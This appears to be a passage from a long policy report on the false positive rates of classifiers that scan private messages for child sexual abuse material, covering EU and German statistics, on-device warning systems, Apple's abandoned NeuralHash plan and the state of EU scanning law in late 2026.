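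X suspended about 2.3 million accounts in 2022 for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, received about 430,000 appeals and reinstated about 4,000 accounts. The Commission could not tell whether these accounts were all in the EU or had anything to do with private messages.

LinkedIn's figures for the second half of 2021 allow a rough estimate of a false positive rate. It processed 8 million images and videos from the EU. Reviewers looked at 75 files as potential CSAM and confirmed 31, of which 25 were new material. If software flagged all 75, it wrongly flagged 44 files out of about 8 million, or one in 180,000. That rate is far lower than one in 100, even though more than half of the flags were wrong. But people use LinkedIn to look for jobs and present themselves to employers, so they presumably post few bath photos or nude pictures meant for a partner. The files LinkedIn scanned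 were probably among the easiest for any classifier to handle.

The Commission admits most of these problems. Providers combined the errors of all their technologies into one figure, so readers cannot separate the errors of classifiers from those of hash matching. In 2024 none of the providers used the EU's standard reporting form, which they said had arrived too late. The Commission also warns that a reversal rate is not necessarily a false positive rate in the statistical sense.

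### Half of Germany's reports

US providers send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards those about German users to the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police. Germany's interior ministry, the BKA and the government's abuse commissioner counted 205,728 such reports in 2024, of which 99,375, or 48 per cent, were not criminally relevant under German law and 106,353 were (BMI, BKA and UBSKM 2025). In 2023, 89,336 of 180,287 reports were relevant, according to a parliamentary paper (Bundestag 2025).

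The proportion has changed little since. Meister (2026) writes in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day in June 2026, two months after the interim regulation had lapsed, and that only slightly more than half were criminally relevant. Meister and Donata Vogtschmidt, the member of parliament who had asked the government for the figures, both call the rest false reports.

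The 48 per cent is a share of reports, not a classifier's false positive rate. Calculating that rate would require the number of benign messages the providers scanned, which nobody knows. Many of the reports also came from other sources, such as hash matches and user complaints, and never involved a classifier. A classifier or moderator may also have correctly flagged a picture that is illegal in the United States but legal in Germany. The Commission cites differing legal definitions in the EU and the US as one reason reviewers reject flagged material.

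The reason may matter less to the people affected. Each of the 99,375 reports passed someone's data, and often their pictures, to an American organisation and then to the German police, although that person had committed no crime under German law.

Most of the relevant reports don't lead to a case either. The BKA passed about 16,000 cases to the authorities of the German states in 2024, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. Several reports may concern the same suspect, which accounts for part of the difference. Others don't lead to a case because investigators can't find out who was using the account, but that doesn't make them false positives either. A paper from the parliament of Lower Saxony, Landtag Niedersachsen, cites a BKA analysis of relevant cases from 2023, in which police could trace the internet address to a customer only 41 per cent of the time.

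### Real abuse material, wrong suspect

A report can also correctly identify abuse material but implicate the wrong person. In 2024, ZAC NRW, the cybercrime prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia whose research classifiers wrongly flagged 5 to 7 per cent of images, declined to open roughly 2,300 investigations because someone had hijacked the accounts that posted the abuse material.

In a test of the software, every one of those files would count as a true positive. Even a perfect classifier would have flagged them, so better accuracy would not have spared the account holders. Evidence of who was logged in at the time can help them, if investigators look for it before they search a home. In these cases, prosecutors evidently found enough evidence to stop early. The providers' error figures would not include such cases unless the account owner won an appeal.

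### From a flag to a closed account

Moderators don't always review what the software flags. In the Commission's report on 2021 and 2022, providers said that reviewers audited samples of the pictures found by hash matching. Google said it reviewed every instance of new CSAM before reporting it.

Human review did not help a San Francisco father whom The New York Times called Mark in an August 2022 article. His toddler had a painful swelling in the genital area, and in February 2021 a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. His phone backed them up to Google Photos, where Google's software flagged them. Two days later, Google disabled his account. He lost his email, years of photographs and his phone number, which was with Google's mobile service.

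Google rejected his appeal. The police searched his data under a warrant and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to contact him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google still refused to reopen the account. It said it stood by its decision and that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. They had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The newspaper found a second father, in Houston, who had much the same experience.

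These were backed-up photographs, but parents also send such pictures by chat. The classifier correctly detected a child's genitals, but nothing in the photographs showed that the nurse had asked for them. Human review is a weak safeguard in such cases, because a moderator who sees only the pictures can't tell that they are innocent.

The BBC reported in 2025 that Instagram had banned several users after wrongly accusing them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. One described sleepless nights and distress at the accusation. Meta, which owns Instagram, quickly restored accounts after the BBC took up the cases, which suggests that its appeals process had failed these users. Meta said that people can appeal if they think it has made a mistake. It acknowledged a technical error affecting some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. Nobody outside the company knows whether a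 classifier, a hash match or a complaint led to these bans, or how many other users were wrongly banned.

Appeal figures support that doubt. In 2021 and 2022, 386 EU users appealed to Google after it disabled their accounts over child sexual abuse, and none got their accounts back. In the next two years, 29 of 513 succeeded. Some people who appeal are guilty, so a low success rate isn't necessarily unfair. But Mark's ban would count as justified in such statistics, even though the police had cleared him.

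No provider has reported that a user took a complaint to court. An innocent user may be unwilling to sue because that would make the accusation public. Some records also remain after a dispute ends. X told the Commission that it keeps data on rule violations indefinitely so that banned users can't wait and then return.

The police also make mistakes. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos. The BKA had evidently not checked the videos, and it admitted the error only after a journalist asked. The case concerned web hosting, not private messages, but a police force that must read hundreds of reports a day can easily make the same mistake with messages.

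### Teenagers' pictures and self-censorship

Nude pictures that teenagers send each other are a large source of doubtful reports. US federal law treats a sexually explicit picture of anyone under 18 as CSAM, even if a 17-year-old took it for a partner of the same age. German law exempts pictures of 14- to 17-year-olds that somebody made with their consent and keeps only for personal use. An American provider may therefore have to report a picture that is legal in Germany, and a moderator and a police officer could then see it. The BKA's totals do not separate these pictures from the rest, but Vogtschmidt argues that the irrelevant reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular.

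Ignoring all such pictures would not work, because an identical one may be the start of blackmail. France received 158,503 reports from NCMEC in 2024, and 28,737 of them concerned the sexual extortion of minors for money or the offence of corrupting minors.

Message scanning can also harm people who are never flagged, if they stop sending messages that they fear a stranger might read. A parent might not send a doctor a photograph of a rash, or an abused child might not describe what happened. No one seems to have measured this effect for message scanning, and the nearest evidence concerns government surveillance. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the June 2013 revelations about the US National Security Agency. Reading about terrorism is different from writing to a doctor, so the size of that drop is weak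 evidence of how large the effect on private messages would be.

### Investigators' time

According to Anderson, Britain's National Crime Agency has 200 staff handling about 100,000 alerts a year. At that rate, Germany's 99,375 irrelevant reports would occupy about 200 people, or fewer if investigators can dismiss such reports quickly.

More reports do not necessarily produce more cases. Denmark received 7,556 reports in 2022 and 10,918 in 2024, but the number of cases it opened fell from 2,474 to 2,097. Either the additional reports were of little use or the police had no time for them. Sweden set up a national operation in 2023 to work through reports it had not prioritized, some of which dated from 2018. If any of those reports involved ongoing abuse, it could have continued for five years after the software flagged it.

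Delay can also occur after an investigation has begun. *Kinderpornografie*, from the news agency dpa, describes a man suspected of killing a 13-year-old girl. He had come under investigation over abuse images long before her death. The article is about how slowly investigators get through large amounts of seized data. It does not attribute this backlog to false reports, but staff who are sorting out irrelevant reports cannot help clear it.

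### Children found through reports

The Commission concludes that thousands of children were identified from 2022 to 2024 and that voluntary reporting appears to contribute significantly to protecting children. Its table lists 22,473 identified children for 2024. But 19,344 of these, or 86 per cent, come from Germany, whose figure covers child victims of sexual abuse in general, including cases unconnected with the internet. The Standard's *AI playing a growing role in child sexual abuse, German report warns* (2026) puts the German figure for 2025 at 20,051.

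Without Germany, the 2024 total is about 3,100 children. This still includes victims whom police in several other countries found by means other than scanning. Austria, one of the few countries that tie their figures to NCMEC reports, received 44,288 reports over three years and identified 25 children, or about one for every 1,800 reports. Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their conviction figures were linked to NCMEC reports. Over the three years, Sweden counted 232 convictions and Estonia 18.

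These numbers are small next to the volume of reports, but they leave out much of the benefit. A report from Austria may lead police to a child in another country. Removing a picture spares the victim from having more people see it, even if nobody identifies the victim. Even 25 children matter, and some of them may have been living with their abuser. The count of victims can also contain errors. According to The New York Times, NCMEC's tally of potential new victims for 2021 included the sons of both fathers whom the police cleared.

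The benefit probably also varies with the method of detection. Romania said it had identified no victims because most of the material was already known internationally. A known picture may show a child whom police rescued years ago, whereas new pictures and grooming conversations are more likely to involve a child in danger now. So the methods that detect new pictures and grooming, which produce the most false positives, may also bring the greatest benefit for each correct flag. The statistics can't confirm this, because no country reports how many children it found thanks to a classifier.

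### The cost ratio and the threshold

A standard rule from decision theory turns these costs into a threshold. Let F be the cost of flagging a benign item, M the cost of missing a harmful one, and p the probability that a particular item is harmful. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not flagging it has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is therefore the better choice when

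p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is as bad as a false flag, the classifier should flag an item only if it is more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the classifier should flag any item with more than a 1 per cent chance of being harmful.

The probability p has to be accurate for the messages the service scans, and a classifier's raw score usually isn't. The invented classifier's scores form two bell curves of equal width, centred on 0.3 for benign pictures and 0.6 for harmful ones. At a score of 0.6, the harmful curve is 90 times as high as the benign one. A picture with that score is almost certainly harmful if half the pictures are harmful, as in a balanced test. But if only one picture in 100,000 is harmful, the probability is about 90 in 100,000, or 0.09 per cent. Flagging the picture then makes sense only if a miss is more than about 1,100 times as bad as a false flag.

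The table applies the rule to the same classifier and the same base rate of 1 in 100,000.

| A miss is worse than a false flag by a factor of | Best threshold | Recall | False positive rate | False flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 21% | 0.007% | 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 49% | 0.12% | 250 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 77% | 1.2% | 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 0.45 | 93% | 6.7% | 7,200 |

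Someone who believes that missing an abuse image is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag should accept a false positive rate of about 1 per cent with this classifier, but someone who believes it is only 100 times as bad should not. Part of the dispute over scanning is about how much worse a missed image is, not how well the software works.

M should be less than the full harm of child abuse, because a correct flag does not always prevent abuse. Using the full harm would justify almost any number of false flags. If one correct flag in 1,000 leads police to a child they would not otherwise have found, M is a thousandth of the value of that rescue, plus the value of removing the picture. Few false flags end like Mark's, so F is mostly the harm of a stranger seeing a private message, plus a small chance of something much worse.

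The harm of a false flag (F) also depends on what the service does with it, so the same classifier may need a lower threshold for warnings than for reports to the police. When the police have a backlog, F includes some of the harm of missed abuse, because every false report delays a true one. In that case, privacy critics and investigators who want to reach children sooner have the same reason to raise the threshold.

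The Commission rejects a numerical test of whether scanning is proportionate, arguing that counting rescued children would be neither possible nor appropriate given what abuse does to a child. Many people will agree, but a provider still has to choose a threshold, and any choice implies a value for the factor.

The rule cannot be used to decide whether to scan at all, because it leaves out harms that scanning causes at any threshold, such as self-censorship and weaker encryption. Under the rule, not scanning is the same as setting the threshold too high for anything to be flagged, so scanning at the best threshold can never come out worse.

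## Does running the classifier on the phone avoid the problem?

Running the classifier on the user's phone protects innocent people only if the result stays on the phone. If the phone reports every flag to the provider, it exposes as many private messages as a server that makes the same mistakes. The term "client-side scanning" covers both designs, so an argument against one may not apply to the other.

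### One photograph, six designs

Suppose a 14-year-old girl sends her grandmother a photo of her little brother in a paddling pool, and a classifier wrongly flags it as nudity.

In a design that only warns, the girl's phone asks whether she wants to send the picture. She taps to confirm, the app encrypts the picture, and it arrives a few seconds late. She may be annoyed or embarrassed, but nobody outside the conversation knows that the phone flagged anything.

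In a design that reports flagged messages, the phone also gives the provider the means to read that one message. A moderator then looks at the picture of the boy in the pool, so a stranger sees it even though the classifier ran on the girl's own phone. If the moderator misjudges the picture too, the girl may lose her account, and the provider may report her to the authorities.

| Design | Where the check runs | Who learns of the false flag | What happens to the photograph |
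|---|---|---|---|
| Server scanning | Server | Provider | A moderator may see it |
| Report from the phone | Phone | Provider | A moderator may see it |
| Report after a set number of matches | Phone | Nobody, until the account reaches that number | A moderator may see it with the other matches |
| Warning | Phone | The girl | She can send it anyway |
| Warning with a parent's approval | Phone | The girl and a parent | It waits for the parent |
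| Block | Phone | The girl | She cannot send it |

Scheffler and Mayer write that their figure of one leaked message in every 10 to 100 holds even if the classifier runs on the sender's or recipient's device. They therefore strongly recommend full client privacy, in which nobody outside the conversation learns the result, unless classifiers improve a great deal. Most of the machine-learning systems in the survey already work this way. Only three reported anything to an outsider, all of them for workplaces or parental control, and another three were prototypes that left the question open.

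With a warning, the user also learns of the mistake immediately and can overrule it. Scheffler and Mayer found that some designs that report to a server had no way to inform the sender or handle an appeal.

Warnings about nudity can work at error rates that would be far too high for reports of CSAM, because nude pictures are more common. Suppose a teenager receives 1,000 pictures, five of them nude, and the classifier has 90 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It would give about 14 warnings, of which 4 or 5 would be right. If a classifier with the same error rates searched for CSAM that made up one picture in 100,000, only about one flag in 1,100 would be right. Even if each false warning is harmless in itself, a teenager who finds that two warnings in three are wrong may start tapping through all of them, including the correct ones.

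### Warnings from Apple, Google and Instagram

Apple's Communication Safety is the best-documented warning system. It checks photos and videos that a child receives or tries to send, blurs any that seem to contain nudity, and offers help, such as messaging a trusted adult or blocking the contact. The classifier runs on the device, and Apple says it doesn't get access to the pictures or learn when one is flagged.

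Apple has changed the rules on who else learns of a flag several times. Under its original plan, parents could choose to be notified if a child under 13 opened a blurred photo (MacRumors, 2021). Critics warned that this could out gay children or endanger those with abusive parents, and Apple dropped the notifications before releasing the feature in December 2021. Since 2024, however, if a parent has set a passcode, a child under 13 has needed the parent to enter it before opening a flagged photo. The parent then learns of the flag, even if it is wrong.

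In 2021 the system checked only the Messages app, and parents had to switch it on. Apple (2025) extended it to FaceTime video calls and shared photo albums. By June 2026 it was on by default for everyone under 18, and Apple (2026) announced that it would also detect gore and violence. Adults can switch on a similar feature called Sensitive Content Warning.

With the autumn 2026 software, a child who receives a nude picture through iMessage or in a FaceTime video call can also report the sender. Reporting sends the picture to Apple, which may forward it to the police. The child decides whether to report, so a false flag alone still doesn't reveal the picture to anyone else.

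Google and Meta have similar systems that run on the phone and blur suspected nude images. Google announced its warnings for the Google Messages app in October 2024. They are on by default for under-18s, and Google says it does not learn what they detect. Meta announced nudity protection for Instagram's private messages in April 2024, and it is on by default for teenagers.

Running the classifier on the phone doesn't make a message private if the provider can still read it. Instagram announced the end of its optional end-to-end encryption in 2026. Its nudity protection may keep the result on the phone, but Meta can still scan the same picture with another classifier on its servers.

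### What is known about their errors and effects

None of the three companies seems to have published a false positive rate or recall for its warnings. Tests of free nudity classifiers give only a rough idea of these rates, because the companies use their own models and thresholds.

According to Apple's *Improve Communication Safety & Privacy* (2025), families can opt in to sharing statistics with Apple, including the percentage of pictures and videos flagged as explicit. Apple combines the data from many users and adds protections such as differential privacy so that the figures don't identify anyone.

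That percentage would set an upper limit on the false positive rate, as an audit of a random sample would, although families who opt in may differ from those who don't. Apple could publish it without looking at any pictures. Scheffler and Mayer recommend this kind of anonymous measurement so that users can check what companies claim about their systems.

Meta said in July 2025 that 99 per cent of users had kept nudity protection on, and that over 40 per cent of the blurred images received in private messages in June had stayed blurred. It also said that people who saw a warning before forwarding a suspected nude image decided against it about 45 per cent of the time.

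Many users seem to accept the warnings, but these numbers don't measure how much harm the warnings prevent. Some people would have changed their minds about forwarding a picture anyway, and Meta gave no comparison with users who saw no warning. An image may stay blurred because the recipient didn't want to see it or because they never got round to opening it. The 99 per cent figure may partly reflect how seldom people change default settings.

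Child-safety groups are more confident. *Tools to combat online harms* (2025), from the British children's charity NSPCC, concludes that blurring on the device can protect children effectively, particularly in encrypted chats. It is based on a literature review and discussions with 25 experts, so it supports the idea but does not measure how often the warnings work.

### Britain's plan to block nude pictures

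The British government wants phones to go beyond warnings. On 8 June 2026 it gave Apple, Google and other companies three months to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude pictures. The UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* complained that Apple's detection did not cover the camera, third-party messaging services or search. (Apple's own guide says that it covers pictures a child selects to share in some third-party apps.)

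In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the culture secretary said the companies had made significant commitments, including progress on blocking pictures instead of blurring them. She said these were not enough and promised a law, but gave no date. The government may reconsider if the companies act first.

Under the principles in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), phones must block nude images in every feature, including the camera and third-party apps, and the filter must be on by default. Only an adult who has passed a robust age check could take, view or send such images.

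This plan would keep the result on the phone, since the government says companies must not collect any data. But each false positive would be more serious, because the girl with the paddling-pool picture could no longer tap to confirm, and if the phone stopped her from taking the picture, she would have nothing to send. If a phone wrongly flagged swimwear as often as the free classifiers wrongly flagged safe pictures in Panchal and colleagues' test, it would block between 7 and 51 of every 100 beach photographs a teenager took.

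The companies have raised this problem with ministers. The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* reports their concern about holiday photos and pictures sent to a doctor. Even a perfect classifier wouldn't solve the medical case. If a 17-year-old photographs a rash on her breast for a doctor, the classifier would correctly detect nudity and the phone would block the picture.

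The government's stated aim of making nude pictures "impossible" for children would also require a stricter threshold, which increases false positives. The invented classifier with two overlapping bell curves would have to flag 54 per cent of benign pictures to catch 99.9 per cent of harmful ones. Real classifiers may separate the two groups better, but none can catch everything without blocking many innocent pictures. A workable law would have to accept that some nude pictures get through.

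Supporters have a strong reason for wanting a block that children cannot bypass. A frightened child may tap through a warning because a blackmailer tells her to. The government cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, which reported that 91 per cent of online child sexual abuse reports in 2024 contained material made by children themselves. Offenders often obtain such pictures by grooming or blackmail. The charity's service for young people who want their own pictures removed received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025.

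The government also says the British company SafeToNet has shown that blocking is achievable. SafeToNet's HarmBlock software checks pictures on the phone, and the company's chairman says it is tamperproof and that no data leaves it. The announcement gives no error rates.

### Apple's abandoned plan to report matches

In August 2021, on the day it announced Communication Safety, Apple announced another system that would have reported people. The system would have searched for known CSAM in photos users were about to upload to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage service. It did not use a classifier and would not have checked messages.

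The phone would have computed a perceptual hash of each photo with Apple's NeuralHash function and compared it with an encrypted list of known CSAM hashes. The encryption would have hidden the result from both the phone's owner and Apple. Each photo would have gone to Apple with an encrypted voucher. Each matching photo's voucher would have contained one piece of a key, and Apple would have needed about 30 pieces to open any of the matching photos' vouchers. Apple's reviewers would then have checked the matching pictures and reported confirmed CSAM.

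Apple set the threshold at 30 matches to protect innocent users. It cautiously assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly match one photo in a million, a much higher rate than its tests had shown, and estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. At one in a million, someone with 10,000 photos would have an average of 0.01 false matches, so reaching 30 by chance would be practically impossible. The main weakness of this estimate is that false matches can cluster, since 30 nearly identical photos of one scene could all match the same entry.

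The same safeguard would fail with a typical classifier. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 100 photos in a collection of 10,000 innocent ones. Apple's error estimates are therefore no evidence that a phone could safely report what a nudity classifier finds.

Critics objected mainly to what the list might contain. According to Scheffler and Mayer, one of the strongest criticisms was that governments would press Apple to search for other material, such as political images. Apple planned to use only hashes that child-safety groups in at least two countries had supplied, and suggested that outside auditors could check the list. Researchers have since proposed ways for a provider to prove that a particular picture is not on the list, and to tell users after a delay that the system has revealed their pictures.

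These proposals work for a list because it has definite entries, so a provider can prove that a particular protest poster is not on it. A classifier's rule is spread over millions of numbers, with no entries to check, so the provider cannot easily prove that the classifier will ignore every protest poster.

Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 but kept Communication Safety. The following year it explained that searching for one kind of content would make bulk surveillance possible and could create demand for searches of encrypted messages.

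### What a phone-sized classifier gives up

A phone has less memory and processing power than a server, and a large model drains its battery. How much accuracy is lost depends on how far the developer shrinks the model. In *MobileNets* (2017), Howard and colleagues at Google designed image classifiers for phones. Their standard model had 4.2 million adjustable numbers and recognised 70.6 per cent of pictures in a test with 1,000 categories. VGG-16, a much larger model, had 138 million and recognised 71.5 per cent. But when the researchers cut their model to half a million, it recognised only 50.6 per cent.

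Phones have become much faster since 2017, so developers rarely have to shrink a nudity classifier that far. But the largest models, such as LlavaGuard, are still too slow to check every picture. In Panchal and colleagues' test, LlavaGuard caught twice as many sexual images as the much smaller FalconsAI, but it wrongly flagged more than three times as many safe ones.

The two models ran at different settings, so these figures can't be compared directly. If their scores follow bell curves of equal width, LlavaGuard set to FalconsAI's false positive rate of 7 per cent would catch about 56 per cent of the sexual images, compared with FalconsAI's 41 per cent. By this rough estimate, the small model's recall is 15 percentage points lower, though some of that difference may come from training rather than size.

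Model size seems to matter less for grooming. Hamm and McKeever's language model was small enough for a modern phone, and their even smaller support vector machines probably made fewer mistakes. But a classifier that uses only the data on one phone can't take into account what a contact does elsewhere. A provider might notice that an adult has written to 200 children in a week, but each child's phone holds only one of those conversations.

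A developer could keep a large model on a server and use cryptography to run it on messages the server cannot read. In Scheffler and Mayer's survey, this and other private forms of machine learning typically took half a second to 10 seconds per item, which is slow for a chat.

Putting the classifier on the phone also helps people who want to evade it. An offender can try altered versions of a picture on his own phone until the classifier fails to flag one, and if the phone only warns him, nobody else learns of the attempts.

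### Could a warning system become a reporting system?

The best-known defence of client-side scanning is *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, who held senior technical posts at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its cyber security arm. They wrote that they had found no reason why such techniques could not be implemented safely in many situations. One of their ideas is a language model that runs entirely on the phone, looks for signs of grooming, and encourages the user to report the conversation to a moderator.

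Anderson, who opposes mandatory scanning, concedes that an alarm under the user's control might well be lawful, but he raises practical objections. In research that Levy and Robinson cite, the model ended up looking for words such as "sweetie", which many affectionate relatives also use. Nudging users to report also depends on a moderator answering. He cites a survey in which half of the victims of serious sexual extortion had tried to report it to the platform, and says companies often handle such complaints badly because moderators cost money.

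He is more worried about designs in which the provider learns the result. If a provider learns of a 60 per cent probability that a child is being groomed, it could be liable for doing nothing. Calling the child to find out would be expensive, so he expects the provider to close the suspect's account instead. If the warning stays on the phone, the provider never receives the estimate, so it doesn't have this reason to close an innocent person's account.

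*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson and 12 other computer security experts, argues that client-side scanning creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone and that its help to law enforcement is doubtful. Once a phone can search private content for one purpose, a government can demand that it search for another, and users have no reliable way to check what the phone is looking for.

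Most of these arguments are about systems that report, and only one also applies to warnings. A small change to the software could make it send the result to the provider. Scheffler and Mayer accept this but answer that a similar change would let most encrypted messaging apps send the provider everything their users write. People who use these apps already rely on researchers, journalists and the law to detect or prevent such a change.

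A dishonest provider doesn't need a nudity classifier to spy on its users, but as Scheffler and Mayer acknowledge, a change that sent out all messages would be more obvious. Copying every photograph to a server uses a lot of data, whereas a classifier's flag is tiny and easy to hide in an app's normal traffic. A working classifier also makes it harder for a company to tell a government that detection is impossible. The Next Web quotes the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who calls client-side scanning "the least evil approach" but says it creates an infrastructure for scanning messages.

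Communication Safety's history supports both sides. In five years it has expanded to more apps, more users and new kinds of content, much as critics of scanning predicted. But Apple still does not receive flags automatically, and it abandoned the system that would have reported people. The risk is greater if the law requires the classifier to be built into the operating system. People who distrust a messaging app can switch to another, but few can avoid both Apple's and Google's phone software.

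Kamara and colleagues prefer user reports and metadata analysis to automatic content detection. Apple's new reporting button combines a warning with a user report. The software finds the picture, but nobody outside the conversation sees it unless the recipient chooses to share it. The button is less useful if the child is afraid of the sender or trusts him.

### When both people want the exchange

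A warning works only if the person who sees it is willing to heed it. It can help a child who is sent a nude picture they didn't ask for, or one who is having second thoughts about sending one. Adults who trade abuse images will ignore it. Britain's planned block would not stop them either, because they could pass the age check and switch the block off.

Reporting can catch such people unless they are careful. Scheffler and Mayer point out that a sender and recipient who cooperate can encrypt a picture themselves before putting it into the app, and no scanner could then recognise it without breaking encryption in general. They suspect that most would not take the trouble, although they know of no research on this. The 1.5 million items that Meta found in the EU in 2024 suggest that many people who share abuse material make little effort to hide it.

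Teenage couples also want to exchange explicit images, and they are better off if the classifier doesn't report them. According to Anderson, about a third of teenagers send each other such images as part of flirting. He warns that if a classifier began reporting these pictures, large numbers of young people could suddenly lose their accounts. A warning lets them reconsider without involving a moderator or the police.

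The main drawback of keeping results on the phone is therefore the loss of reports about willing offenders. Anderson cites British figures from Levy and Robinson that indicate how much could be lost. In one year, the US clearing house sent 102,842 reports to the National Crime Agency, which passed 20,038 of them to local police. The authorities arrested over 6,500 suspects or interviewed them under caution, and "safeguarded" over 8,500 children.

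Anderson thinks these numbers exaggerate the benefit. "Safeguarded" can mean that a child was taken into care or merely that a parent accepted a caution. He estimates that the reports led to about 750 prosecutions, under 3 per cent of the 27,233 prosecutions for indecent images in 2019, but a report can be useful without leading to a prosecution. The figures also don't show how many of the reports came from private messages or depended on a classifier, so we can't use them to work out how many suspects Britain would miss if phones gave only warnings.

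## How reliable must message scanning be under EU law?

EU law sets no maximum error rate for software that scans private messages. The rules in force require the software to be "sufficiently reliable", meaning that it must make as few errors as possible, but they don't make anyone responsible for testing it. The Child Sexual Abuse Regulation (CSAR), the permanent law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, contains much the same requirement. In early December 2026, negotiators were still arguing over whether providers could scan everyone's messages or only those of suspects.

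### What the interim rules demand

EU privacy law normally forbids messaging and webmail providers from examining their users' messages. An interim regulation of 2021 made an exception for providers that search for child sexual abuse, but it expired in April 2026. A new interim regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), replaced it in July and exempts only providers that meet a list of conditions.

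One condition is that the software must "limit to the maximum extent possible the rate of errors". The provider must also put right the consequences of any error without delay. The preamble makes clear that false positives are the main concern.

Nobody can apply this test literally, because software that never flags anything has no false positives. The regulation sets no minimum recall, so each provider decides how much abuse it is willing to miss. A provider could choose almost any threshold and argue that it had kept errors as low as possible for its chosen recall.

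The same test applies to all three kinds of detection, but some of the other conditions differ.

| Condition | Known CSAM | Unknown CSAM | Grooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on errors | As few as possible | As few as possible | As few as possible |
| A person must confirm the find before the provider reports it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Provider must show how it followed the data protection authority's advice | Only for technology new to the EU | Only for technology new to the EU | Always |
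| Limit on what the software may use | Strictly necessary data | Strictly necessary data | Relevant indicators, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child |

Human confirmation is the strongest of these safeguards, but it covers only reports to the police or to organisations that fight child abuse. For closing an account, the regulation requires human oversight in general and human intervention "where necessary". A provider could therefore lock someone out because of a classifier's score, without human confirmation.

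The rules on redress have a similar gap. A provider must have a complaints procedure. If it removes content, blocks an account or suspends a service, it must tell the user that they can go to court and how to complain to the company or the data protection authority. Users can also go to court if a provider has wrongly reported them. But the regulation doesn't specifically require the provider to tell them about a report, so someone whose account stays open may never learn that they were reported.

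### Who checks the software

The regulation doesn't require an independent test. Before using a technology, a provider must assess the risks to people's data and consult the national data protection authority, which can give written advice. These authorities also monitor the scanning. They can ask whether the software is up to date and intrudes on privacy as little as possible, but they don't have to run it on a test set. Providers that were already using a technology have eight months to complete the consultation if they start it within a month and cooperate.

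The main check on errors is therefore the providers' own reports. Each provider must publish the "numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" of the different technologies it uses. The regulation doesn't define the ratio, so providers could still calculate it in different ways, as they did in the earlier reports, which were hard to compare as a result. The Commission could set a single method in the standard reporting form, which the regulation required it to produce within three months.

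Providers must publish these figures from 1 February 2027, and the Commission's evaluation is due in February 2028, according to the Swedish campaigner Alexandersson (2026) in *Chat Control 2*. Negotiators hoped to agree on the permanent law on 8 December 2026, almost two months before the first error figures are due.

### The same test in the permanent law

The Commission's CSAR proposal would allow authorities to issue detection orders, which oblige a service to search for abuse. The software would again have to be "sufficiently reliable", with errors limited as far as possible. The proposal sets no numerical threshold either, and it applies the same test to known CSAM, unknown CSAM and grooming.

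The test requires only the best available performance, so it would let a provider use a classifier that makes far more errors than hash matching if nobody had a better one. Wilde objects that nobody could check compliance for unknown material, but her argument holds for recall and not for false positives.

The proposal also requires human oversight, a complaints procedure for users and human intervention where necessary, particularly when the software detects possible grooming. Reports would go to a new EU Centre, which would discard clearly unfounded ones and pass the rest to the police. The Council of the EU's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026), a negotiating text from February, includes sharing expertise on detection among the Centre's tasks. The Centre's screening could spare some innocent people a police inquiry, but by then the provider and the Centre would both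 have handled their messages.

The future of this test depends on whether detection orders survive. The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed on a new negotiating position on 26 November 2025. The new position dropped the explicit obligation to scan all private messages, according to a report quoted in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. Critics said it instead put indirect pressure on companies to scan voluntarily.

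### The lapse in April and the renewal in July

In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the 2021 regulation by two years. Parliament took its position on 26 March 2026. Patrick Breyer, a former MEP who campaigns against scanning, wrote that Parliament had first rejected the automated assessment of unknown private content by a single vote. Parliament and the Council could not agree in time, and the regulation expired on 3 April. Arab News' *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026) reported that four days later the Commission urged them to "dramatically speed up" their work.

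The lapse lasted almost four months, but there seem to be no official EU-wide figures on reports during that time. In Germany, the BKA received at most about a tenth fewer reports per day in June 2026 than in 2024. This doesn't show that message scanning contributes few reports, because some providers may have continued to scan and many reports may have concerned public posts, which the lapse did not affect.

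On 9 July Parliament amended the Council's text to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, and the Council accepted the amendments. The new regulation runs until 3 April 2028 and does not apply to messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" also rule out using the exception for client-side scanning before encryption.

The exclusion leaves WhatsApp outside the temporary rules, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The Council said that accepting the exclusion in these rules did not determine its position on the permanent ones, according to the CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*.

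### Where the talks stood in December 2026

By late November, negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from the CSAR too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. They had not agreed on how far providers could scan unencrypted messages voluntarily, or whether a judge would have to approve the scanning.

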